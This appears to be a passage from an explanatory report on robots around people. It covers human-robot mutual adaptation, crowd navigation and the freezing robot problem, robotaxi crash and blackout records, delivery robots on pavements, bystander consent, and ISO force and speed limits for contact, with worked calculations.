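The robot can adjust to the person too. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a robot that first estimates how willing its partner is to change. In the paper's example, a robot and a person carry a table through a door. The job goes better if the robot faces the door, because its forward sensor then has a clear view, but the person may start turning the table the other way.

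Each person in the model has an *adaptability* $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the chance that they will switch to the robot's way after seeing it. The robot starts by treating the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely. If the person sees which way the robot is turning the table and still insists on the other way, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by $1-\alpha$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In a simplified version without random behaviour, they become 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and the average estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to 0.17. The robot keeps trying to turn the table its own way while the likely gain is worth the delay, and otherwise switches to the person's way.

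In an online test, 69 people clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. All had initially chosen the worse direction. With the mutually adaptive robot, 57% ended up turning the table the robot's way, compared with 26% for a robot that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. Participants rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than one that never switched to the person's direction.

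The robot has to remember enough to interpret people correctly. In a pilot with 30 people, the robot used a version of the model in which people respond only to the previous step. In 23% of cases, person and robot kept switching direction, like two pedestrians dodging the same way, and the robot mistook stubborn people for flexible ones. Using the last three steps worked better.

People were also learning about the robot. In a later experiment, 58 people carried the table and then met the robot in a simulated hallway. Of those who had refused to adapt while carrying the table, 79% refused again in the hallway, and some explained that they had seen the robot give in before. The robot had treated each person's adaptability as a fixed trait, but it depended partly on what the person had learned about the robot.

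### Does such a robot steer people?

The doctoral thesis *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, 2017) argues for robots that take account of the quality of people's decisions and "actively guide" them. This is hard to object to in the table-carrying task, because one way of carrying the table was better and a person who refused about twice got their way.

In an experiment with 43 people, those who started out with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves were more likely to follow it. As the woman becomes frail, she may fit that description better each month. A robot that leads whoever gives way would lead her most, whether or not it was right. The estimate of her adaptability also records how easily she gives in, which a manufacturer could use to sell her things.

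The robot measures what is "better" with a score that engineers chose. They can score a table's orientation fairly, but whether she eats at six or seven is up to her. The problem Carroll and colleagues describe also applies here, because a robot that changes what she wants may then score well for satisfying her.

A robot's guidance would be more acceptable if the robot explained it. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2017 paper, extends the model to a robot that can speak. If the robot says that it can't see the door from the other end of the table, its human partner can judge whether that is a good reason. A reasonable rule would let the robot lead only when it can state its reason and the person can easily refuse. The robot should also discard its estimate of that person's willingness to yield when the task ends.

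### Fixed habits or a better fit?

The case for a robot with fixed habits is that people learn slowly. If each change left the woman unsure of the robot for two weeks, she would be unsure of it for about half the year with monthly changes, but for only four weeks with two changes a year. A robot that changes a little every day may seem steady to her, but it is harder for visitors to predict, because a grandchild who comes each weekend faces a week of changes at once.

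The case for an adaptive robot is that fixed habits can become dangerous, as when a robot keeps handing a full cup of tea to someone whose grip has weakened. People can also dislike rigidity from the start. In the hallway study by Goyal and colleagues, a robot that chose its passing side at random and kept to it seemed less competent than robots that responded to the walker.

That result also suggests that the conflict is smaller than it looks. The responsive robots changed their path at every meeting, but they always took the side that the person left free. The people who stood their ground had also correctly predicted that an adaptive robot would give in. People can predict changing behaviour if they can see what it responds to. Slow changes that come from training data are much harder to follow, because people can't see the data.

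One compromise is to let the robot adapt within fixed bounds. It might learn which mug the user wants and when, but always approach from the front, at the same speed, and stop at the same word. The bounds need a fixed reference point. A robot that may lower the height at which it hands over the mug by a centimetre a week could lower it by half a metre in a year without breaking the rule. It would be safer to measure every change from the last version the user agreed to, and to ask the user before going beyond the bounds.

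The robot should announce bigger changes, such as putting the tea on the table instead of handing it to her. *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) describes learning between partners as alternating between two stages, adapting to each other and then communicating to keep what worked. A message on a screen may not be enough. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) draws on a theory of classroom learning to argue that people need contrasting examples as well as repetition. The robot could use an empty mug to demonstrate the old handover and then the new one, once for the woman and again when the carer next arrives. A four-year-old may not follow this, so the robot's movements around the child should stay as constant as possible.

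The woman should also be able to undo a change she dislikes. This is easy for a stored preference, but undoing a skill by restoring last month's weights would also remove everything else the robot had learned since, perhaps including a safety fix. And if the robot keeps training on the same recordings, it may learn the unwanted habit again a few weeks later. The robot therefore has to store her refusal as a lasting instruction that later training can't override.

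## How do robots share corridors, pavements and roads with people?

A home robot can learn over several months that its owner needs more time to step aside. But on her trip to the clinic, the 78-year-old woman comes across machines that have never encountered her before. A driverless taxi takes her there, a delivery robot comes towards her on the pavement, and a supply cart rolls down the corridor outside the waiting room. These machines have to rely on a general model of how people move.

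### How people make room for one another

The classic model comes from Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*. They describe a walking person as if forces were pushing her about:

$$\frac{d\mathbf v_i}{dt}=\frac{v_i^0\,\mathbf e_i-\mathbf v_i}{\tau_i}+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf f_{ij}+\sum_{w}\mathbf f_{iw}$$

The left side is the acceleration of person $i$. The first term on the right adjusts her present velocity $\mathbf v_i$ towards her preferred speed $v_i^0$ in direction $\mathbf e_i$ over a time $\tau_i$. If the woman likes to walk at 0.8 metres per second, someone has slowed her to 0.5, and $\tau_i$ is half a second, she speeds up at 0.6 metres per second squared. The terms $\mathbf f_{ij}$ and $\mathbf f_{iw}$ push her away from other people and from walls, more strongly as the gap shrinks. The full model also includes attraction, for example towards a friend.

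These few rules reproduce much of what real crowds do. Simulated walkers form lanes in each direction, alternate at narrow doorways and clog when there are too many of them, as *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) describes.

The "forces" only represent what people want. *Computer Simulations of Pedestrian Dynamics and Trail Formation* notes that they need not come in equal and opposite pairs, as physical forces do. The woman may step round a cart that does not move for her. The same formula can therefore describe two people who each give way a little, or one person who does all the avoiding.

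### Why a careful robot freezes

Suppose the clinic corridor is 2.4 metres wide and the woman is walking down the middle towards the cart. She takes up half a metre, which leaves 95 centimetres on each side. The cart's software allows for her drifting up to 20 centimetres either way each second, so the gap it can treat as safe on each side shrinks by 20 centimetres for every second it predicts ahead. The cart is 60 centimetres wide, so when it predicts more than 1.75 seconds ahead, it finds no safe gap and stops in front of her.

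Trautman and Krause described this *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that better forecasts of each person's path would not be enough to solve it. Suppose two nurses walking side by side take up the middle 1.4 metres of the corridor. A perfect forecast of where they would walk if the corridor were empty leaves 50 centimetres on either side, too little for the cart. But they would move over by 10 centimetres for a colleague, and probably for a cart. The forecast is wrong because it leaves out the robot's effect on the nurses.

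The remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. In Trautman and Krause's method, the probability of a whole set of paths is

$$p(\mathbf f^R,\mathbf f^1,\dots,\mathbf f^n\mid z)\ \propto\ \psi(\mathbf f^R,\mathbf f^1,\dots,\mathbf f^n)\;p(\mathbf f^R\mid z)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(\mathbf f^i\mid z)$$

Here $\mathbf f^R$ is the robot's path, $\mathbf f^1$ to $\mathbf f^n$ are the people's paths and $z$ is what the robot has seen so far. Each $p(\mathbf f^i\mid z)$ is a forecast for one person alone. The factor $\psi$ falls towards zero if any two paths come too close at the same moment. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths and follows its own.

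Suppose the forecast for the nurses alone gives an 80% chance that they keep to the middle and a 20% chance that they move over. If the cart goes ahead, $\psi$ might be 0.01 if they keep to the middle, which would be a near-collision, and 1 if they move over. Multiplying each probability by its $\psi$ gives 0.008 and 0.2. After rescaling so that they sum to 1, the cart's forecast is now 96% that the nurses will move over, so it goes ahead.

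That is usually right, but the confidence comes from assuming that everyone avoids collisions. The calculation still gives 96% if the woman is looking at her appointment card or can't turn her walking frame quickly. A robot that relies on people to cooperate needs to check that they are doing so, and be able to stop if they aren't.

Trautman, Ma, Murray and Krause tested joint prediction in a busy university cafeteria and reported 488 runs in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015). Their best version did about as well as a person steering the robot remotely, at crowd densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that forecast people's movements without allowing for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

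Many later systems learn to avoid people by reinforcement learning in simulated crowds. The robot gains points for reaching its destination and loses them for collisions or for coming too close, so nobody has to write down how people cooperate. *Frozone* (2020) adds a rule to a learned controller. The robot uses an ordinary camera to work out where it could freeze and obstruct people, and turns away from that zone early. It froze less often and reached its goal more often than the methods its developers compared it with. They still concluded that a robot can't avoid freezing altogether unless people cooperate.

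Crowds also make it harder for a robot to work out where it is. A robot that locates itself by the walls may lose track of its position when people block its view of them. It may then have to choose its direction and point its camera partly to see something it recognises.

### How researchers judge a robot's manners

Francis and colleagues set out eight principles for how robots should move around people in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023). A robot should be safe, comfortable to be near, legible and polite. It should also be socially competent, understand the people and robots around it, take the initiative in avoiding trouble, and suit its behaviour to the context.

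Researchers can easily count a robot's collisions, time its trips, and record how long it spends within a set distance of someone, such as 1.2 metres. Comfort is harder to measure because researchers have to ask people how they felt, and people may not remember a robot that passed them in three seconds.

The measures also conflict. Suppose one cart stops whenever anyone comes within 3 metres. It never touches anybody or enters anyone's personal space, but a one-minute trip takes four minutes and people queue behind it. A second cart passes a woman at 40 centimetres without slowing down, and she presses herself against the wall. It also has no collisions, and it arrives in a minute. The second cart scores better on collisions and trip time combined, but anyone who had watched both would probably object to that result. Trip time usually covers only the robot's time. Counting the seconds that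 people lose would lower the first cart's score, and counting how far they have to step aside would lower the second's.

Much of the testing takes place in simulated crowds, because they are cheap and nobody can get hurt. But what the robot learns depends largely on how the designer makes the simulated people react to it. If they ignore the robot, it learns to keep well away from people and freezes in a real corridor. If they always step aside, as they do when the social force formula treats the robot as another pedestrian, it learns that it can push through. A robot trained and tested on the same formula can score very well without ever having encountered young children or people who are slow or distracted.

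*Quantitative Description of Pedestrian Dynamics with a Force based Model* (2009) argues that pedestrian simulations should reproduce measurements from real crowds, such as the flow of people through a bottleneck. A simulation could get that flow right on average and still be wrong about how one person behaves in front of one robot. In the hallway experiments by Goyal and colleagues, the young adults did most of the avoiding themselves, so a simulation fitted to them would overestimate how far a frail woman will move.

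### The robotaxi crash record

Far more evidence exists on driverless taxis than on corridor robots, because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires their operators to report crashes. Most of it concerns Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is Waymo's own. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with nobody behind the wheel. It compares the cars' crash rates with rates of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly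 rarer, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar overall conclusion by a different method. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same four urban areas. The table below shows Waymo's crashes alongside the number human drivers would have had over the same distance at their usual rate.

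| Crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that a person would probably report to the police | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Involving one vehicle only | 4 | 27 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
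| Fatal | 0 | 1.1 | – |

The first three rows are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less. The last three, which matter most to people outside the car, are compatible with anything from a large improvement to a higher risk. Human drivers would have had about one fatal crash over that distance, so the absence of deaths is only weak evidence of safety.

Waymo's newer figures are more informative about cyclists. They cover more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026, and Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It also reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists, or 56 fewer. That works out at about nine crashes where human drivers would have had 65, a difference far too big to be chance. An independent repeat of this analysis would be useful, since it covers over five times as many miles as Teoh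 and colleagues had.

The main objection to all these comparisons is that companies and ordinary drivers report different things. Waymo had to report scrapes that no driver would mention to the police, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of all 736 Waymo crashes and dropped 78% as too minor for a reasonable person to have called the police. This was a judgement, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. One rough check is that police had been involved in 68% of the crashes they kept and 16% of those they dropped.

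Injury comparisons also favour robotaxis because they often drive with nobody inside to be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the more serious crashes across all driverless operators with those of human drivers. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the crashes with a driverless car and 66% of those with a human driver. Leaving out empty cars raised the driverless share to 44%, so they explain an estimated 42% of the gap. Empty cars don't explain the 68% fall in crashes overall, and the effect doesn't apply to injuries to people outside the car, such as the woman crossing the road.

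The age of other people's cars explains very little of Waymo's lower rate of injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars with driver-assistance features. But the human average also includes impaired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not by itself make a driverless car "safe".

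Differences in the streets are harder to rule out. Both groups' figures exclude motorways, but 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo does not publish its mileage by kind of road, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate for each. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and Austin had too few miles to tell.

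Waymo's record isn't evidence of other companies' safety either. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business, had 41 reportable driverless crashes over the same years but did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. It stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path.

The evidence is mostly against the idea that robotaxis avoid blame by braking abruptly and getting hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven cars, though this difference could just about be due to chance. Waymo's cars ran into the back of others 91% less often than human-driven cars did. Jang compared types of crash without using mileage, and also found that driverless cars were seldom the striking vehicle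 in rear-end crashes.

The total number of incidents matters to people on the street, as well as the rate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that driverless and highly automated cars in the US had 5.4 incidents with injury or damage per million miles in 2025, down from 9.4 in 2024. Their mileage grew by a factor of about 3.3 over the same period, so the number of incidents rose by a factor of 1.9. The overall change is good for people on the street if the new miles replaced human driving, but not if they added to total traffic.

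At the crash rates in *Rise of the machines*, a Waymo trip would have to involve more than three times as much driving as the human-driven trip it replaced to result in as many crashes. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a finding that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's do. That adds to traffic but is far too little to cancel the safety benefit. The comparison doesn't apply when a Waymo replaces a bus ride, because that trip adds a car to the road.

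### Failures without a crash

Driverless cars can obstruct a road without crashing, by stopping and staying there. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars began stopping at dark traffic lights. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

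The authority also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably a count of stops rather than cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. Fortune (2025) put the company's whole San Francisco fleet at hundreds of cars, so many of them must have stopped more than once.

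The cause resembles the freezing robot problem on the scale of a city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, as the company explained in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, but the requests came all at once and the answers were slow.

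A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. If each of 500 cars asks for help every two hours and an answer takes 30 seconds, two or three remote workers can keep up. If a blackout makes every car ask every five minutes, the company needs 50 workers. With fewer, the queue grows and the cars wait in the road. Waymo would not tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has per car. A US senator's inquiry found that standards and qualifications for these workers vary widely between companies (Markey, 2026).

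A crash rate can't reveal this kind of risk, because it treats each mile as a separate trial. Human drivers make more mistakes, but at different times, while a fleet running the same software can make the same mistake everywhere on the same evening, quite possibly when ambulances are busiest. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen cars after an earthquake, flood or fire.

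In July 2026 the head of NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. By then Waymo had driverless operations in 11 US cities, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Waymo told California's regulator that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in only a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). That may be a fair description of the one blackout it covered.

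School buses are a clearer test of whether a fix works. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. After reports that its cars were driving past these buses, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 of them in December 2025 for a software update, which it said had reached every car by mid-November. Most of the incidents under investigation happened after that mid-November date. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars in November 2026 to find out whether the update had failed. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

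Waymo responds that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, though a car is cited only if somebody catches it. Human drivers pass stopped buses too, and without their rate per mile we can't tell whether Waymo's cars are worse. But the kind of error is worrying, because a car that stops and then sets off again has apparently detected the bus without applying the rule that it must wait until the lights go off. Crash tables need not include any of the 25 cases unless the car hit a child.

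A Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, and the child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into the crash in January 2026.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

Delivery robots are slower and lighter than cars, so they should cause fewer serious injuries, but the evidence about them is much poorer. NHTSA wrote its reporting order for vehicles on public roads, and there seems to be no comparable public record of injuries, blocked wheelchairs or vandalism on pavements. In *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, McClure (2026) says the robots too often fail to understand the rules of the road or pavement. That is consistent with the school-bus cases, but McClure gives no rate.

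Individual accounts show how harm can happen. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, wrote in CityLab about crossing a road at the University of Pittsburgh. A delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed, leaving her stuck in the road as the lights changed. For most pedestrians, a robot stopped on a ramp is a minor nuisance because they can step onto the kerb beside it.

Where obstacles such as lamp posts and bins narrow a pavement to 1.2 metres, a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide leaves half a metre, which is too little for a robot 55 centimetres wide. One of them has to back up to a wider place. If the robot simply stops, it avoids a collision, but the wheelchair user has to do the backing up. A better rule would make the robot reverse and forbid it to wait on ramps, at crossings or in doorways. The operator could mark these places on the robot's map, as the STRANDS team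 did with its "no go" zones.

Passers-by also do unpaid work for the robots. *With a Little Help of Humans* (Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss, 2022) describes how people in Tallinn stopped to free delivery robots stuck in snow. Such help is friendly, but it makes the robots look more capable than they are. A company could come to rely on it, leaving the public to do part of the company's maintenance. People who can't lift a robot out of a snowdrift, including some older people, would have to walk round it through the snow.

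Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes plans in some American cities to use revenue and shared data from the robots to improve pavements and make them more accessible. A robot that drives the same route every day could report each broken slab and missing ramp, information that many cities lack. Robots and wheelchairs can both use narrow stretches if the city widens them before letting the robots in, but if it lets the robots in first and waits for their fees to fund the work, wheelchair users will struggle to get past them for years.

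### Do bystanders have to agree?

The woman chose to take a driverless taxi, but the people crossing in front of it and the patient in the delayed ambulance had no say in whether it was there. Critics argue that companies are imposing risk and inconvenience on people who never agreed to either and who gain little from the service.

One reply is that pedestrians never agreed to live with other people's cars either. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while they quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive reports that he wants to judge the technology on data from millions of miles, not on a single viral video.

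This argument is largely right about collisions. Replacing a human driver with a safer machine on the same trip lowers the risk to everyone on the route, and it would be strange to require their permission for that. The evidence is weaker for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's own analyses show fewer injury crashes with both, but the independent study had too few such crashes to confirm this, and its estimate for crashes with cyclists was slightly worse for Waymo than for human drivers. A ban that kept human drivers on those trips would also impose a risk on bystanders, probably a larger one.

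The comparison with cars is less helpful to the companies on enforcement, because treating robotaxis like cars would mean stricter enforcement than they have had so far. Society did not obtain each pedestrian's consent to cars, but it attached conditions to driving, including licences, insurance and penalties. A driver who blocks an ambulance can be fined or jailed, according to NHTSA's statement. In July 2026 San Francisco was still considering whether to fine robotaxi companies for the same thing (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026).

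The comparison also fits delivery robots poorly. A robotaxi replaces a car on a road that already has cars. A delivery robot may also replace a courier's car, but it moves the delivery onto the pavement, where people had been free of vehicles. This might help drivers and cyclists on the road while making wheelchair users on the pavement worse off.

Any argument from net safety has a weakness, because the average can improve while particular people are made worse off. Suppose that robotaxis in a city prevent 50 injuries a year and that stalled ones delay ten ambulances. The total may well favour the robotaxis. But the city does not have to accept the ten delays to prevent the 50 injuries, because the company could hire more remote workers or program its cars to clear the road. Net safety is a good reason to prefer robotaxis to human drivers, but it does not justify tolerating a fault that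 the company could fix.

Asking everyone nearby for permission can work in a hospital ward but is impossible on a street. The practical substitute is consent through elected bodies, which is uneven. In California, a state commission oversees robotaxi deployment, but San Francisco's firefighters and police had to deal with the stalled cars. At a hearing in March 2026, city officials said that removing the cars was not the city's job, and Waymo's representatives agreed that emergency crews should not have to do it. San Diego's council called for more safeguards in September (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). New rules in Texas go further, requiring licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

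This kind of collective consent means little unless people know what they are consenting to. Waymo publishes data on its crashes and mileage, which is more than most of its competitors do. Yet when San Francisco's supervisors asked how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, its representatives declined to say. As a condition of operating, a city could reasonably require companies to publish the number and length of stoppages, and the number of blocked emergency vehicles and school-bus violations, for each million miles. For delivery robots, it could also require them to publish how often a robot blocked a ramp or made somebody turn back. The public would have to report some of these incidents, because a robot that doesn't detect a wheelchair user's difficulty will not record it.

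## How are injuries from contact and falls prevented?

Unlike a driverless taxi, which should never touch a pedestrian, a home robot comes within reach of people whenever it hands someone a cup. The two established ways to protect people near a robot arm are to make it stop before anyone reaches it or to limit its speed so that a collision wouldn't hurt.

The formulas for both come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that a broader standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, now contains the same contact limits. Neither document is meant for homes, and Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, note that the companion standard for robot manufacturers explicitly excludes consumer products for the home. The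 formulas are still a good starting point for home robots because the physics of a collision is the same there.

### Stopping before anyone arrives

Under the first strategy, called *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot must keep at least this distance from a person:

$$S=v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+B+C+Z$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other. $T_r$ is the time the robot takes to detect the person and react, $T_s$ is the time it then takes to stop, and $B$ is the distance it covers while braking. $C$ allows for a hand that gets past the edge of the sensor's view before the sensor detects it, and $Z$ allows for errors in the measured positions.

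Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds, covering 15 centimetres as it brakes. With 20 centimetres for the two margins, the robot's side of the sum is 45 centimetres. The rest depends on who is coming:

| Person | Speed | Distance the person covers | Protective distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 78-year-old woman, walking | 0.8 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.77 m |
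| Usual assumption if the robot can't measure the speed | 1.6 m/s | 0.64 m | 1.09 m |
| The grandchild, running | 3 m/s | 1.20 m | 1.65 m |

Stopping the robot whenever someone comes near takes up some floor space in a factory. In a kitchen 2 metres wide, the robot would stand still most of the time anyone was in the room, and it could never hand over a cup. The strategy also requires sensors that can detect everyone in time. If a child runs out from behind a sofa a metre away, the robot detects the child too late.

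Engineers therefore often combine the two strategies. The robot stays within the contact limit when somebody is near and moves faster when nobody is. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes this approach.

### How fast may a robot touch someone?

The second strategy, *power and force limiting*, treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass $m_R$, the part of its weight that takes part in the collision. The person's body has an effective mass $m_H$, and the spring is the skin and flesh, with stiffness $k$. When the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the force is greatest, and the tissue holds all the energy that has gone out of the motion:

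$$\frac12\,\frac{m_Rm_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2=\frac{F^2}{2k}$$

The left side is the lost energy of motion, and the right side is the energy in a spring that pushes back with force $F$. If $F_{\max}$ is the largest force allowed, the fastest permitted approach is

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac1{m_R}+\frac1{m_H}}$$

For an adult's chest, ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 newtons when the robot keeps pressing and twice that, 280 newtons, when the contact lasts less than half a second. The chest has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre (25,000 per metre) and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. ISO estimates the robot's effective mass as half its moving parts plus whatever it carries, so an arm with 26 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load counts as 15 kilograms. Then

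$$v_{\max}=\frac{280}{\sqrt{25{,}000}}\sqrt{\frac1{15}+\frac1{40}}=1.77\times0.303\approx0.54\ \text{m/s}$$

The robot hits the person's chest at the speed of a slow walk, with 2.16 joules of kinetic energy. At maximum compression, the chest is pushed in by 11 millimetres and stores 1.57 joules. The remaining 0.59 joules is the kinetic energy of the robot and the person moving together.

On these figures, the force peaks about 33 milliseconds after first contact. As *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* points out, a robot that stops only when it feels a contact reacts too slowly to reduce this first peak much. The limit therefore has to apply before contact, whenever contact is possible.

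The limit also depends on what the robot is holding. Zanella and colleagues explain that ISO's force limits assume a contact area of about one square centimetre, and that the permitted speed changes in proportion to the area. If the robot is unloading a fork and the tines touch the woman over a twentieth of a square centimetre, the permitted speed is less than 3 centimetres per second, so in practice the robot should point the fork away from her. The 2025 standard is consistent with this reasoning, since it now applies the word "collaborative" to a particular use of a robot rather than to the robot itself.

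### The limits assume healthy adults

The force limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. Pain normally starts well before injury, so the limits are cautious for people like those in the study. They are less reliable for other kinds of contact. Research had found that pain also depends on the size and shape of the contact, so DGUV, the German association of accident insurers, began a later study with differently shaped probes.

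They are much less reliable for other kinds of people. ISO's published description (ISO, 2025) suggests that ISO 10218-2 excludes places where "the public or non-working adults have access". The next table uses the same robot and chest stiffness as the example above but varies the person. The halved limits for frail people and children, and the child's effective mass, are illustrative guesses.

| Person | Force limit | Effective mass | Permitted speed |
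|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult, free to move | 280 N | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| Healthy adult, back against a worktop | 140 N | cannot recoil | 0.23 m/s |
| Frail adult, free to move | 140 N | 40 kg | 0.27 m/s |
| Child, adult force limit | 280 N | 10 kg | 0.72 m/s |
| Child, half the adult limit | 140 N | 10 kg | 0.36 m/s |

In the fourth row, the formula perversely allows the robot to hit a child faster than an adult, because a lighter body is pushed away more easily and its flesh is squeezed less. But being pushed away may make the child fall, and the collision would leave the child moving at 0.43 metres per second, three times as fast as the adult in the first row. A fall is probably the main danger for the woman too, since a painless nudge could make her lose her balance and break her hip. The formula limits pain at the point of contact and does not account for what happens afterwards,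 including falls.

A person's height also matters, because an arm that passes at the woman's waist is roughly level with a four-year-old's face, where ISO's limits are much lower and don't increase for brief contact. Older people may also be injured at forces closer to those that cause pain, because their bones are more fragile.

Researchers cannot ethically run impact tests on young children to find better limits. Some use substitutes, such as the pig tissue in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026), but that work covers hands and fingers. For now, a household would do best to set the robot's speed well below the adult limit and have it keep its arms still when a child is within reach.

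### When stopping makes a robot fall

Both strategies assume that a stopped robot is safe. This is true of an arm on a bench, but an *actively balanced robot*, such as a two-legged humanoid, falls over if its motors stop. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article by an industry supplier, argues that an emergency stop that cuts the power can therefore be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it.

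The energy of a fall is the robot's weight multiplied by the distance its centre of mass drops. For a 60-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, that is

$$E=mgh=60\times9.81\times0.9\approx530\ \text{J}$$

This is about 340 times the 1.57 joules in the permitted touch on the chest, but the two figures are only roughly comparable. The fall could release 530 joules in total, most of which would go into the floor and the robot's own frame, while the 1.57 joules are absorbed by one spot on one person. The 1.57 joules also mark the start of pain, and there is no good figure for the start of injury. Energy thresholds for injuries from robots are scarce, and most available data come from medical cases and car crashes. On the other hand, a person under a falling robot may have the floor behind them and be unable to recoil. If 1% of the fall's energy went into the woman's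 chest, it would be more than three times the permitted amount.

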